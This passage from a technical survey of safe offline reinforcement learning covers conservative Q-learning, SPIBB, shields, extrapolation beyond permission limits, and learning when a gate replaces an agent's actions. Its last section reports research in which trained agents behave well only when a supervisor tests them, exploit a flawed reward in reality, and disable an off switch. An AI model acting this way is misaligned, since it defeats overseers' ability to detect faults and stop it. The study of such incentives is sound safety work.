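Conservative Q-learning lets the learner consider any action but lowers the values of those that are rare in the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose Q to minimise

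k · (E_{a∼π}[Q(s,a)] − E_{a∼π_β}[Q(s,a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s,a) − target)²],

averaged over the states in the log. The target is the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The first term lowers the values of actions that the new policy π likes, the second raises the values of actions that the logging policy took, and the third keeps the estimates close to the data. The constant k sets the strength of the correction.

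When values are stored in a table, each update subtracts k · (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1) from the target. Suppose k is 0.1 and the new policy takes an action half the time. The penalty is 0.025 if the logging policy took that action 40% of the time, and 0.9 if it took it 5% of the time. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough k keeps the estimated value of the new policy at or below its true value.

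The derivation assumes that every action has a positive probability in the log. A forbidden action has probability zero, so the penalty would require dividing by zero. If the values are stored in a table, the first term would keep lowering the forbidden action's value without limit, because there are no data to counteract it. In a neural network, the same weights also produce the values of permitted refunds, so the forbidden action's value may fall much less. The method probably discourages forbidden actions in practice, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

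### The guarantee for pessimism

Both the penalty in conservative Q-learning and the low estimates discussed earlier are forms of pessimism. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses a version that works backwards from the last step of the task. At each step it estimates the value of every action and subtracts an allowance for error, Γ(s,a). Γ must be chosen so that, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error in every estimate. The policy then takes the action with the highest reduced value.

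Suppose a log contains 100 poor actions, each tried once and worth 0 on average, and one good action, tried 900 times and worth 1 on average. Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The luckiest poor action will typically have earned about 2.5, so a learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average will choose it. Let Γ be 4/√N, where N is the number of times an action was tried. With a probability above 99%, all 101 recorded averages are within their Γ of the true values. Subtracting Γ gives the good action a score of about 1 − 4/30, or 0.87, and the lucky one about −1.5.

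Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best policy π* by at most

2 · Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ(s_h,a_h)],

where h runs over the steps of the task. Only the uncertainty along the best policy's path counts. In the example, the shortfall is at most 2 × 0.13, or about 0.27, however many poor actions the log contains. The theorem does not require overlap for every policy or a finite concentrability coefficient.

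If the best policy needs a forbidden action, though, the log contains no results for that action. Without further assumptions, Γ must then cover the whole range of possible values, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. For a class of problems called linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve much on this guarantee with the same log.

The size of Γ depends on what the developer assumes. In a linear model, rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. Suppose the shop assumes that a refund's value changes linearly with its amount, and its logged refunds are spread evenly from $0 to $200. Jin and colleagues' formula then gives a Γ only about twice as large for a $320 refund as for a $200 one, and both shrink as the log grows. This is reasonable if the linear relationship continues past $200. If fraud jumps just above the limit, Γ is far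 too small, and a supposedly pessimistic learner may recommend the forbidden refund.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Published comparisons of these methods are hard to interpret. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often tune their algorithms by running them in the target environment, without reporting how much. The scores therefore depend partly on trial runs that an offline learner is not supposed to have. For an agent with restricted permissions, every such run would need someone's approval.

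Jackson and colleagues propose a test that reports the score for each number of trial runs allowed. They note that most of the methods they examined had been tested only on simulated robot tasks, and that none was strong on every dataset. Two algorithms they assembled from parts of earlier ones did substantially better than established methods.

Some later research has tried to make conservative methods less cautious. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) update values over several recorded steps at a time. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the logging policy and reduces the tendency to underrate good actions. Their method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline learning tasks.

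*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses no penalties. It trains several models of the environment that agree on the logged actions but can disagree elsewhere, then trains an agent to do well on average across the models and to adapt once it starts acting. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality data, and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. Staying close to the log is therefore not always necessary for a high score, but these agents can try things out after training, which a gate may prevent.

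### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

A developer who already has a working agent may care most about not making it worse. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a method, SPIBB, that changes the old policy only where the log has enough data. The old policy is called the baseline, π_b. Let N(s,a) be the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and let N_min be a threshold that the developer chooses. The new policy follows three rules:

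- If N(s,a) is below N_min, copy the baseline's probability π_b(a|s).
- Among the other actions, find the one with the highest estimated value and give it all the probability that the baseline gave to this group.
- Give the rest of the group zero.

The method then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues illustrate one policy update with four actions. The table uses their numbers and adds a forbidden fifth action with the highest estimate.

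| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough data? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 |
| 5 (forbidden) | 5 | 0 | No | 0 |

Action 4 looks better than action 3 but keeps its old probability because its estimate is based on too few cases. The forbidden action has a count of zero, so the method also keeps its baseline probability of zero, however high its estimated value is.

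This works only if the baseline is the policy as executed, after the gate and the reviewers have acted. If a developer instead used the language model's own probabilities, and the model proposed a $320 refund in 40% of cases like the desk, SPIBB would copy the 40%. The new policy would then pay these refunds if someone removed the gate. The proof also requires the baseline to be the policy that produced the log, and that policy includes the gate and the reviewers as well as the model.

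Copying executed actions can also fail where staff approved some requests and refused others. In the earlier example of requests for about $120, an agent that copied only the approval rate would pay a random 82% of them. The fraud rate among its refunds would be 13.6%, compared with 3.4% in the log. To copy the old policy properly, the shop must keep its reviewers or add the information they relied on to the state.

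Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most a margin that shrinks as N_min grows. This margin can be very large for realistic thresholds. One of their experiments uses a grid of 25 squares, where an agent moves in four directions and earns 1 for reaching the goal. There, their theorem would require a threshold of about 33 million observations for a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence, before counting any estimated improvement. Their experiments used thresholds such as 20, so the evidence that SPIBB works with small logs is experimental.

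That evidence is fairly strong for small problems. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with new logs and examined both the average result and the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the log beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large logs contained only one or two examples of them. SPIBB did at least as well as the baseline, except with low thresholds and logs of only ten trajectories. Another method, which planned for the worst case everywhere, stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading to the goal.

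A looser version of SPIBB may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. This version would also exclude the forbidden action, and it did better than the stricter one in most of the experiments, although the proof doesn't cover it. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB with a neural network that steered a simulated helicopter. It improved on the baseline, while an ordinary network trained on the same logs did worse. In the experiments on small problems, every action had some chance of appearing in the log, so they tested how SPIBB handles rare actions but not forbidden ones. The rule for forbidden actions follows from the formula alone.

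### A shield computed from a log

Under SPIBB, a policy counts as safe if it is not much worse than the baseline, but the baseline itself may do harm. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a requirement about harm and use the log to compute which actions meet it. The developer supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which states can follow each action. The probabilities of those transitions come from the log.

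First, the method estimates how often each action leads to each possible next state and puts an interval around the estimate. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the interval extends on each side by

η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the number of times the log contains the action in that state, and δ is the probability that the interval misses the true value. For δ = 0.001, η is about 0.28 with 50 samples and 0.028 with 5,000. The experiments allow a total failure probability of 10%, which the method divides equally among all possible transitions, so a δ of 0.001 corresponds to a model with 100 transitions.

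The method then computes the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Let V be 1 in a target state and 0 in an unsafe one. Elsewhere,

Q_safe(s,a) = min_T Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′), and V(s) = max_a Q_safe(s,a),

where T ranges over all transition probabilities inside the intervals. The shield allows an action if Q_safe(s,a) is above 1 − θ, where θ is the highest acceptable risk.

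Suppose 5% of refunds of a certain kind turned out to be fraudulent, fraud is the only unsafe outcome, and θ is 0.2. With 50 samples, the worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.28, or 33%, so the shield forbids the refund. With 5,000 samples it is about 8%, so the shield allows it. A shield computed this way can allow more actions as new data arrive, even if the estimated risk stays the same.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ_total, every action the shield allows has a true risk of at most θ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Here δ_total is the total failure probability. But the shield doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. An agent could take a 10% risk at each of five steps, each allowed by the shield, and have a 41% chance of harm over the whole run.

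#### Tests on four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with SPIBB and with another method, which penalises uncertain values. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the averages of all the runs and of the worst ten. Only unsafe states carried negative rewards, so a negative score means the policy sometimes reached one.

| Benchmark | Task | States | Result with the shield |
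|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal in a random network with five traps | 50 | Average starts slightly below zero, but is better than without the shield |
| Wet Chicken | Keep a boat near the edge of a waterfall | 26 | Average stays above zero, and the worst runs generally improve |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 64 | Scores are almost never negative, but with little data the agent does not reach the goal |
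| Pacman | Cross a maze while avoiding two ghosts | About 118,000 | The worst runs beat the average without the shield, whatever the size of the log |

The shield helped most when the log was small. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded methods usually reached similar scores. The choice of θ needs care, because more data narrows the intervals and lets more risky actions through. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline did worse as the log grew.

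These results come from problems with few states and actions. The shop would have to decide which states are unsafe and list everything that could follow each message or payment, which is much harder for a conversation than for a maze. The baselines in all four benchmarks also mixed in random actions, so every action had some chance of being taken. The experiments therefore did not test the method on a log made under a strict permission limit.

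Two details could let a forbidden action back in. If the baseline is unknown, Galesloot and colleagues estimate it from the counts in the log and give every action the same probability in states the log does not contain. With five possible actions, a forbidden refund would get a probability of 20%. The shielded baseline also divides the probability of unsafe actions equally among all actions the shield allows, even if they are not in the log. A developer can avoid both problems by removing forbidden actions from the list of possible actions before training.

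### Dangerous or merely unchecked

Critics often object that pessimism treats all untried actions alike. They are right, and a better penalty can't solve the problem. The shop's $200 limit leaves the same log whether it began as a response to fraud or as a cautious guess, so a method that uses only the log will compute the same penalties and policy in both cases.

Avoiding an untried action may still be sensible if the possible harm is large and the log contains a good alternative. The gaps in a log can also be informative. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on many benchmark datasets, pessimistic learners found good and safe policies even when the researchers set every reward to zero or reversed its sign. The people who collected the data had mostly avoided bad behaviour, and pessimism kept the learner close to the data. A log made under well-chosen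 safety limits could have the same benefit. But if rewards have so little influence, a learner may preserve an arbitrary limit that makes customers worse off.

Ni and colleagues show the drawback of this caution in a game with two actions. The first succeeds half the time, and the log contains no examples of the second. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always takes the first action, even if the second would always succeed. Their agent briefly tries the second action and then keeps whichever works better. Over 100 rounds, trying the second action five times would lose at most 2.5 of the 50 successes expected from the first, whereas switching to an action that always succeeds would add 50.

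Experiments are attractive in the game because a failed try loses only one round. In the shop, a try could send $320 to a fraudster, and other agents can do irreversible damage. The agent also cannot run the experiment on its own if a gate still blocks the action.

A method needs information from outside the log to tell whether an action is dangerous or just hasn't been checked. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues uses the unsafe states and the map of possible transitions. If an action has no data and could lead directly to an unsafe state, the worst case is that it will, so the shield forbids it. If the map shows that the action can lead only to states from which the agent can safely reach a target, the shield allows it even though nobody has tried it. For a refund above $200, the shop could supply part of this information by recording why it set the limit.

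## Reaching beyond the log with stated assumptions

A developer who wants to estimate outcomes beyond a permission limit without running new trials has to make an assumption about them. Suppose the shop's gate still blocks every refund above $50, and 2% of the $50 refunds were fraudulent. The log contains no $80 refunds, so the log alone is consistent with any fraud rate at $80 from 0% to 100%. If the manager assumes that the fraud rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points for each extra dollar, the rate at $80 is at most 2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5%.

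Statisticians call this partial identification. The data and the assumption confine a value to a range without fixing it, and a stronger assumption gives a narrower range. Take the earlier example with 1,000 large requests for every 10,000 small ones, where each honest refund counts as 1, and let all the large requests be for $80. The average value of paying everyone then depends on the assumption as follows:

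| Assumption about fraud at $80 | Average value of paying everyone |
|---|---|
| Any rate is possible | 0.891 to 0.982 |
| It differs from the rate at $50 by at most 0.1 points per dollar | 0.977 to 0.982 |
| It equals the rate at $50 | 0.980 |

The middle row uses a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a quantity can change. Let m(a,s) be the average reward from action a in state s. The condition requires that

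|m(a,s) − m(a,s′)| ≤ λ · distance(s,s′)

for any two states. In the shop, the action is paying a claim in full, and the distance is the difference between two claims in dollars. Every logged case then puts a floor under the unlogged ones, and the highest floor is the lower bound:

m(a,s) ≥ max_{s′} [m(a,s′) − λ · distance(s,s′)],

where s′ ranges over the states in which the log contains action a.

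### Choosing a policy by its worst case

Ben-Michael and colleagues use such ranges to improve a fixed rule, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. They split the value of a new policy π into a part that the log determines and a part that it does not:

V(π,m) = E[Σ_a π(a|s) · (π_β(a|s) · r + (1 − π_β(a|s)) · m(a,s))].

For a fixed rule, π_β(a|s) is 1 for the action the rule takes and 0 for every other action. The formula uses the recorded reward r where the new policy agrees with the old rule, and the unknown m(a,s) where they disagree. The recorded reward includes any penalty for the action itself.

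Let M be the set of all functions m that match the log where it has data and satisfy the assumption elsewhere. The method picks the policy with the largest improvement in the worst case:

π_safe = argmax_π min_{m∈M} [V(π,m) − V(π_β)].

The new policy is at least as good as the old rule if the true m belongs to M and the old rule is among the candidates. The proof in the *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* takes one line. Writing V_min for a policy's worst-case value,

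V(π_β) = V_min(π_β) ≤ V_min(π_safe) ≤ V(π_safe).

The log determines the old rule's value, so the old rule's worst-case value is its true value. The method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, and that policy's true value cannot be lower than its worst case. If no change has a positive worst-case gain, the method keeps the old rule, much as SPIBB copies the old policy where data are scarce.

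The guarantee covers the average over all cases, as scored by whoever chose the rewards. Some groups of customers may still be worse off, and so may people whose interests the score leaves out.

Suppose the shop counts an honest refund as 1, a fraudulent one as −19 and a refusal as 0. If a share f of the claims is fraudulent, paying a claim is worth (1 − f) − 19f = 1 − 20f on average, which is positive when f is below 5%. With the assumed slope, f could reach 5% at $80, so the method raises the limit from $50 to $80. Without that assumption, f could be 100% just above $50, so the method keeps the limit at $50.

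A real log also has sampling error, so Ben-Michael and colleagues start from a confidence range instead of a single estimate. If the range for the fraud rate at $50 is 1.5% to 2.5%, the shop starts from 2.5% and stops at $75.

### The cost of caution

Choosing a policy by its worst case can miss large gains, as Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. The bounds widen with distance from the old boundary, so the method stops changing decisions once the worst case turns negative, even if the true effect is positive.

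For example, suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims spread evenly between $50 and $150, and fraud really rises by only 0.05 points per dollar, half the assumed maximum.

| New limit | Gain in the worst case | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| $80 (safe policy) | 90 | 135 |
| $110 (best policy) | 0 | 180 |

The shop loses 45 points by being cautious, but it could not have known this from its log. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that such a loss cannot exceed the sum of the widths of the ranges of possible reward, counting only the cases where the best policy would depart from the old rule. For the shop, this sum is 560 points, so the bound is correct but very loose. It is most useful for showing that the loss is driven by a steep assumed slope and many cases far from the old boundary. If the old rule was already the best policy, the bound is zero.

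### Bail recommendations in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues sought to improve a real fixed rule, the risk assessment in the Dane County experiment. It scores an arrestee's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, and it may add a flag for violent crime. An arrestee gets up to six points for factors such as earlier violent convictions, and four or more points trigger the flag. The flag automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail and maximum supervision.

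A judge received the assessment in 948 of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Comparing these with the other cases shows the effect of the advice at each number of points. The researchers could therefore apply the Lipschitz condition to that effect instead of to the crime rate. This is a weaker assumption if, as they argue, effects vary less from person to person than crime rates do.

They took the slope from the data. Between neighbouring numbers of points, the estimated effect differed by at most 0.016 where the rule had raised no flag and by at most 0.433 where it had raised one. They multiplied both figures by a safety factor, and a factor of 3 gives slopes of about 0.05 and 1.3 per point. An effect on a probability must lie between −1 and 1, so a slope of 1.3 rules out almost nothing. The data could therefore support flagging fewer people but not more.

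The answer also depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag, which Ben-Michael and colleagues left to policymakers and the affected communities. They tried a range of values, with these results:

| Part of the assessment | Change found safe | When the method kept the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for the violence flag | Raise it from 4 points to 6 if a violent crime is at most 7 times as costly as a flag | At 13 times or more, with a safety factor of 3 |
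| Weights behind the violence flag | Give less weight to violent convictions and a violent current charge | At 14 times or more |
| Scores for missing court and for new crime | None | Throughout, because each score has six levels and the log had too little to extrapolate from |
| Recommendation of cash bail | None that survived sampling error | Almost throughout, partly because key combinations of scores were rare |

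Raising the cutoff to 6 would remove 95% of the flags. The data supported such a large change because showing the assessment had little effect on violent crime, except among arrestees with the maximum of 6 points. But showing it increased the judge's use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points among those with more than 4 points. The result for costs of up to 7 held even with a safety factor of 10.

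The formal guarantee for finite samples adds little here. It allows the new rule to be worse than the old one by at least

12 · C · √(ln(1/δ) / n),

where there are two possible actions, C is the largest possible reward or cost, and δ is part of the permitted failure probability. For 1,891 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.48 · C. If the largest value is that of avoiding one violent crime, the theorem permits a loss of nearly half a violent crime per case. The better evidence is that the recommendation barely changed across many choices of slope.

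The method kept the old rule in most of the assessment, but that does not show the old rule is good. A developer who ran the same analysis on an agent's permissions could easily misread a lack of data as support for the existing limits.

### Learning from groups with different limits

Many organisations apply different limits to different groups, and data from a group with a looser limit show what happens beyond a stricter one. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2026) uses this variation to extrapolate.

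Suppose the shop has an eastern branch with a $50 limit and a western branch with a $200 limit. For claims near $50, which both branches pay, the fraud rate is one percentage point higher in the east. At $80, only the west has data, and its fraud rate is 4%. If the difference changes by at most 0.02 points per dollar, it is between 0.4 and 1.6 points at $80, so the eastern fraud rate there is between 4.4% and 5.6%.

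The assumption concerns the difference between the branches, so it allows fraud itself to jump. If fraud jumps at $60 by the same amount in both branches, the western log contains the jump and the estimate for the east includes it. The method gives no estimate above $200, where neither branch has data.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a Colombian loan programme for low-income students. Each region set its own cutoff on a national exam, and the data covered 11,635 applicants in 23 regions. Changing the cutoffs would raise the estimated share who enrol in higher education from 79.44% to at least 80.14%, or about 82 more students, while making 289 more applicants eligible. If the number of eligible applicants could not increase, the estimated minimum gain would fall to about 34 students. Some regions would then lose places to others, although the policy is safe on average.

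The gains are small and depend on slopes the researchers estimated from the regions' overlapping data. When they multiplied the slopes by up to four, the estimated gain shrank gradually but did not vanish. The theorems assume the slopes are given and correct, so they do not cover errors in choosing the slopes from the same data.

### Bounds for one policy and bets on many worlds

To evaluate a single proposed policy, Khan and colleagues take the highest lower bound for each case outside the overlap and average them, then compute the upper bound in the same way. They prove that, as the log grows, the resulting range approaches the narrowest one that the Lipschitz assumption allows. In a test on data about yeast, the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues gave ranges 40–50% wider than theirs. That method needs confidence ranges that hold for all cases at once, which protects a learner choosing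 among many policies but is unnecessary for evaluating one.

Assuming smoothness helps less when a case has many features. The mean squared error of the estimated bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. Halving this error takes about 2.8 times as much data with one feature and 32 times as much with eight. A developer who describes an agent's conversation with dozens of numbers can expect poor bounds from any realistic log.

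Khan and colleagues also consider assuming only that an outcome moves in one direction. If the fraud rate never falls as claims get larger, it is at least 2% for claims above $50. This assumption gives no upper bound on the fraud rate, so it can count against raising the $50 limit but never justify raising it.

Worst-case methods treat an unlikely disaster as seriously as a likely one. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, instead start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world, and update it with the data D. They then choose the policy that maximises

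E[V(π) | D], subject to E[ACRisk(π) | D] ≤ ε.

The average conditional risk (ACRisk) is the chance that the new policy makes a group worse off than the old one, averaged over the groups. The developer chooses the highest acceptable risk, ε.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 95% chance that 3% of $80 claims are fraudulent and a 5% chance that 30% are. The expected fraud rate is 4.35%, below the break-even rate of 5%, so paying these claims looks worthwhile on average. But there is a 5% chance that paying them would make the shop worse off, and a rule that capped that chance at 1% would forbid it. More small refunds would not change the 5% if the two possibilities, like worlds A and B, differ only above the refund limit.

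Jia and colleagues applied their method to a security score from the Vietnam War. The US military combined 20 measures of each region into a score from 1 to 5, and air force commanders used it when choosing targets for air strikes. Earlier research had found that the strikes were largely counterproductive. The learned score rated most regions as more secure than the original did, and gave more weight to economic and social conditions and less to military ones. Nobody can test the learned score in that war, so its predicted benefits depend on the prior wherever the original rule left no data.

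### When harm jumps at the limit

Smoothness across the old boundary is plausible for student loans, since students just above and below an exam cutoff probably differ little. It is much less plausible for safety limits, because people often set them exactly where harm rises sharply or where an action becomes irreversible.

World B from the earlier example is such a case, because fraud jumps to 30% as soon as a claim passes $50. A refund above the limit is then worth 1 − 20 × 0.3 = −5 points on average, but the method would still raise the limit to $80. The shop would pay 300 more claims and lose 1,500 points. The calculated gain of at least 90 points depended on the theorem's assumption, which is false in World B.

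Estimating the slope from the data does not solve this problem. In the water tank example described earlier, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The tank never overflows in the log, so the recorded damage is zero at every level. The largest difference in damage between neighbouring levels is therefore also zero, as is any multiple of it. A learner that set its slope this way could conclude that opening the valve at 99 litres is harmless.

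The data can show that an assumed slope is too low, but only if there are enough cases. In the yeast experiment, Khan and colleagues checked whether the estimated outcomes changed faster than the assumed slope allowed inside the logged region. A slope of 2 passed the check in at least 99.5% of samples of up to 5,000 cases, but in only about 11% of samples of 10,000. Even a slope that passes with unlimited data may be too low beyond a permission limit.

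The choice of distance can also hide a jump. Moving a file to a recycle bin and erasing it may take almost identical commands, but only the move is reversible. Khan and colleagues advise using knowledge of the field to choose the features and the distance. For an agent, a sensible distance would have to reflect what an action changes and whether someone can undo it, which is harder to measure than a sum of money.

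Whatever slope is assumed, these methods cannot narrow the range of possible rewards for an action that never appears in the log, because the lower bound starts from logged cases of the same action. If the developer never supplied a refund tool, the range for refunds covers every possible reward. To narrow it, the developer would need a further assumption linking refunds to some other action in the log, such as issuing store credit.

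### Evidence for the assumed slope

The shop can first work out how wrong its assumption would have to be to change the decision. Raising the limit to $80 breaks even overall if fraud climbs by 0.2 percentage points per dollar, twice the assumed maximum. It also breaks even if fraud jumps to 5% just above $50 and stays there. The manager can then check whether fraud might rise this much, though the calculation doesn't show that the assumption is true.

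Data from beyond the limit are the best evidence. Another branch may have paid larger claims, or staff may have handled them by phone. The shop can also investigate claims that the gate refused. If the shop investigated 300 randomly chosen claims between $50 and $80 and found six frauds, the 95% range for the fraud rate would be about 0.9% to 4.3%. This would rule out a jump to 30% among the people who currently make such claims, and the whole range is below the break-even rate.

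A record of why the shop set the limit is weaker evidence but can still help. If the shop set it after a run of fraud at $60, that would count strongly against a gentle slope, whereas a limit set as a cautious guess would be no evidence either way.

All of this evidence describes behaviour under the old limit. Zhang and colleagues assume that moving a cutoff changes outcomes only by changing who gets the treatment. But exam candidates can respond to a new cutoff to some extent, and fraudsters have a strong reason to do so. Once the shop pays claims of up to $80, more people may invent claims for $79, including some who do not appear in the records of refused claims.

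### From single decisions to long runs

The applications to bail, student loans, yeast data and air strikes all treat each case as one decision followed by one outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only first arrests, so that one case could not affect another. An agent's actions shape its later states, so a developer would need assumptions about those states as well as about rewards.

Uncertainty about single steps also accumulates over a run. Suppose a new policy takes 20 unlogged steps, all of which must succeed, and the assumptions put the chance of success at each step between 96% and 98%, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then between 0.96²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 44% and 67%, so a range of two percentage points at each step becomes a range of 23 points for the run.

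The shop can sometimes treat a whole run as a single decision. The action could be "allow the agent to pay this claim", the state could be the claim and the customer's first message, and the reward could be the result after thirty days. Everything the agent does later in the conversation then becomes part of the outcome. This should bring the problem close to the one Ben-Michael and colleagues solved, provided the rest of the agent stays the same and conversations do not affect each other.

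The smoothness assumption then has to hold for the whole conversation. It could fail if customers with claims above $75 usually ask for a replacement as well, and the agent has never handled such a request after paying a refund. The approach is also better suited to decisions that occur once per run, such as a refund. A coding agent with wider permissions might use them at hundreds of points in one session, each time changing the files it works on next. Treating all of those uses as one action leaves few comparable runs in the log and no obvious way to measure the distance between them.

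## How to record and learn from actions that were blocked or replaced

The methods described so far learn from executed actions. When a gate or a reviewer blocks or replaces an action, the log may also contain the agent's original proposal, and the developer has to decide whether to attribute the result to the proposed action or to what was executed instead.

Suppose the shop's gate now turns every proposed refund above $50 into a hand-over to staff. The agent proposes to refund $120 for a coat that never arrived. The gate hands the case over, a staff member sends a new coat, and the case earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that 90% of such hand-overs end well, but that only 70% of direct refunds would, because the agent would pay some false claims. The log cannot show the 70%. A learner that averages rewards could credit them in four ways:

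| Action that gets the credit | Learned value of refunding $120 | Learned value of handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.9 | No data |
| Executed action | No data | 0.9 |
| Both, with the same reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Proposed action, minus a penalty of 0.3 | 0.6 | No data |

Crediting the proposal gives the right value as long as the gate stays, because proposing a refund then leads to a hand-over. If the shop removes the gate, the agent will pay the refund and earn 0.7 on average instead of 0.9. Crediting the executed action gives a value for hand-overs that doesn't depend on the gate, but it provides no evidence about refunds. The penalty discourages the agent from proposing refunds, but the 0.6 reflects the size of the penalty rather than how refunds turn out.

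*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a combined method that stores both the penalised proposal and the executed action. In this example, the proposal would have a value of 0.6 and the executed action 0.9, so the agent would learn to hand these cases over on its own.

### Two policies in one log

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It assumes that the agent's chosen action is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption by adding one function,

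P_A(a|π,s),

which is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The policy as written, π, is the virtual policy, and the policy that an observer would see in the executed actions is the empirical policy. In the shop, the virtual policy describes the agent's proposals and the empirical policy is the logging policy.

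For a gate that examines one proposal at a time, P_A is the sum given earlier for the logging policy. A gate can also remove forbidden actions and rescale the rest:

P_A(a|π,s) = π(a|s)/Z if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the permitted actions. If the agent would refund $320 with probability 0.4, offer $200 with probability 0.3 and hand over with probability 0.3, this gate changes the probabilities to 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

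P_A can also depend on the whole policy. A supervisor might test the agent in other situations, or inspect its neural network, before letting it act. A log row with only one proposed action and one executed action would not explain the supervisor's decision.

### What each learning rule converges to

Suppose the agent can hand a case over at once, which is worth 0.7, or ask for a photo. After the photo it can refund $120, refund $90 or apologise, and these actions are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 if executed. A reviewer replaces half of the proposed $120 refunds with apologies and allows everything else.

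Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[max_a′ Q(s′,a′)],

where R(s,a) is the average reward and the expectation is over the next state s′. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same with or without the reviewer. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the resulting policy is optimal for an environment without interventions.

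Sarsa, another standard method, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action. It has two versions when a reviewer can change that action. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy and ignores interventions, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the next executed action. It accounts for interventions at later steps but not at the current one, and for some problems its equations have no solution.

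A developer can also skip these equations and search for the policy with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and favouring the ones that score best. This approach adapts fully to the reviewer.

| Learning rule | Learned value of asking for a photo | First step | Proposal after a photo | Average reward in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | 0.9 | Ask for a photo | $120 | 0.6 |
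| Empirical Sarsa | 0.6 | Hand over | $120 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward maximisation | 0.8 | Ask for a photo | $90 | 0.8 |

Adapting to the reviewer is useful here because it teaches the agent to propose refunds that staff will accept. But it can also teach an agent to avoid supervision. Langlois and Everitt distinguish an incentive to seek out situations with fewer interventions from an incentive to shape the policy into one the supervisor will let through. Direct reward maximisation creates both incentives, empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither.

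#### Experiments with a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in either place. When the agent is about to act for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

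Each method learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages below follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of a switch.

| Method | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

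An agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would average 1.8. Agents trained with evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only when tested. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In a second environment, a supervisor can stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

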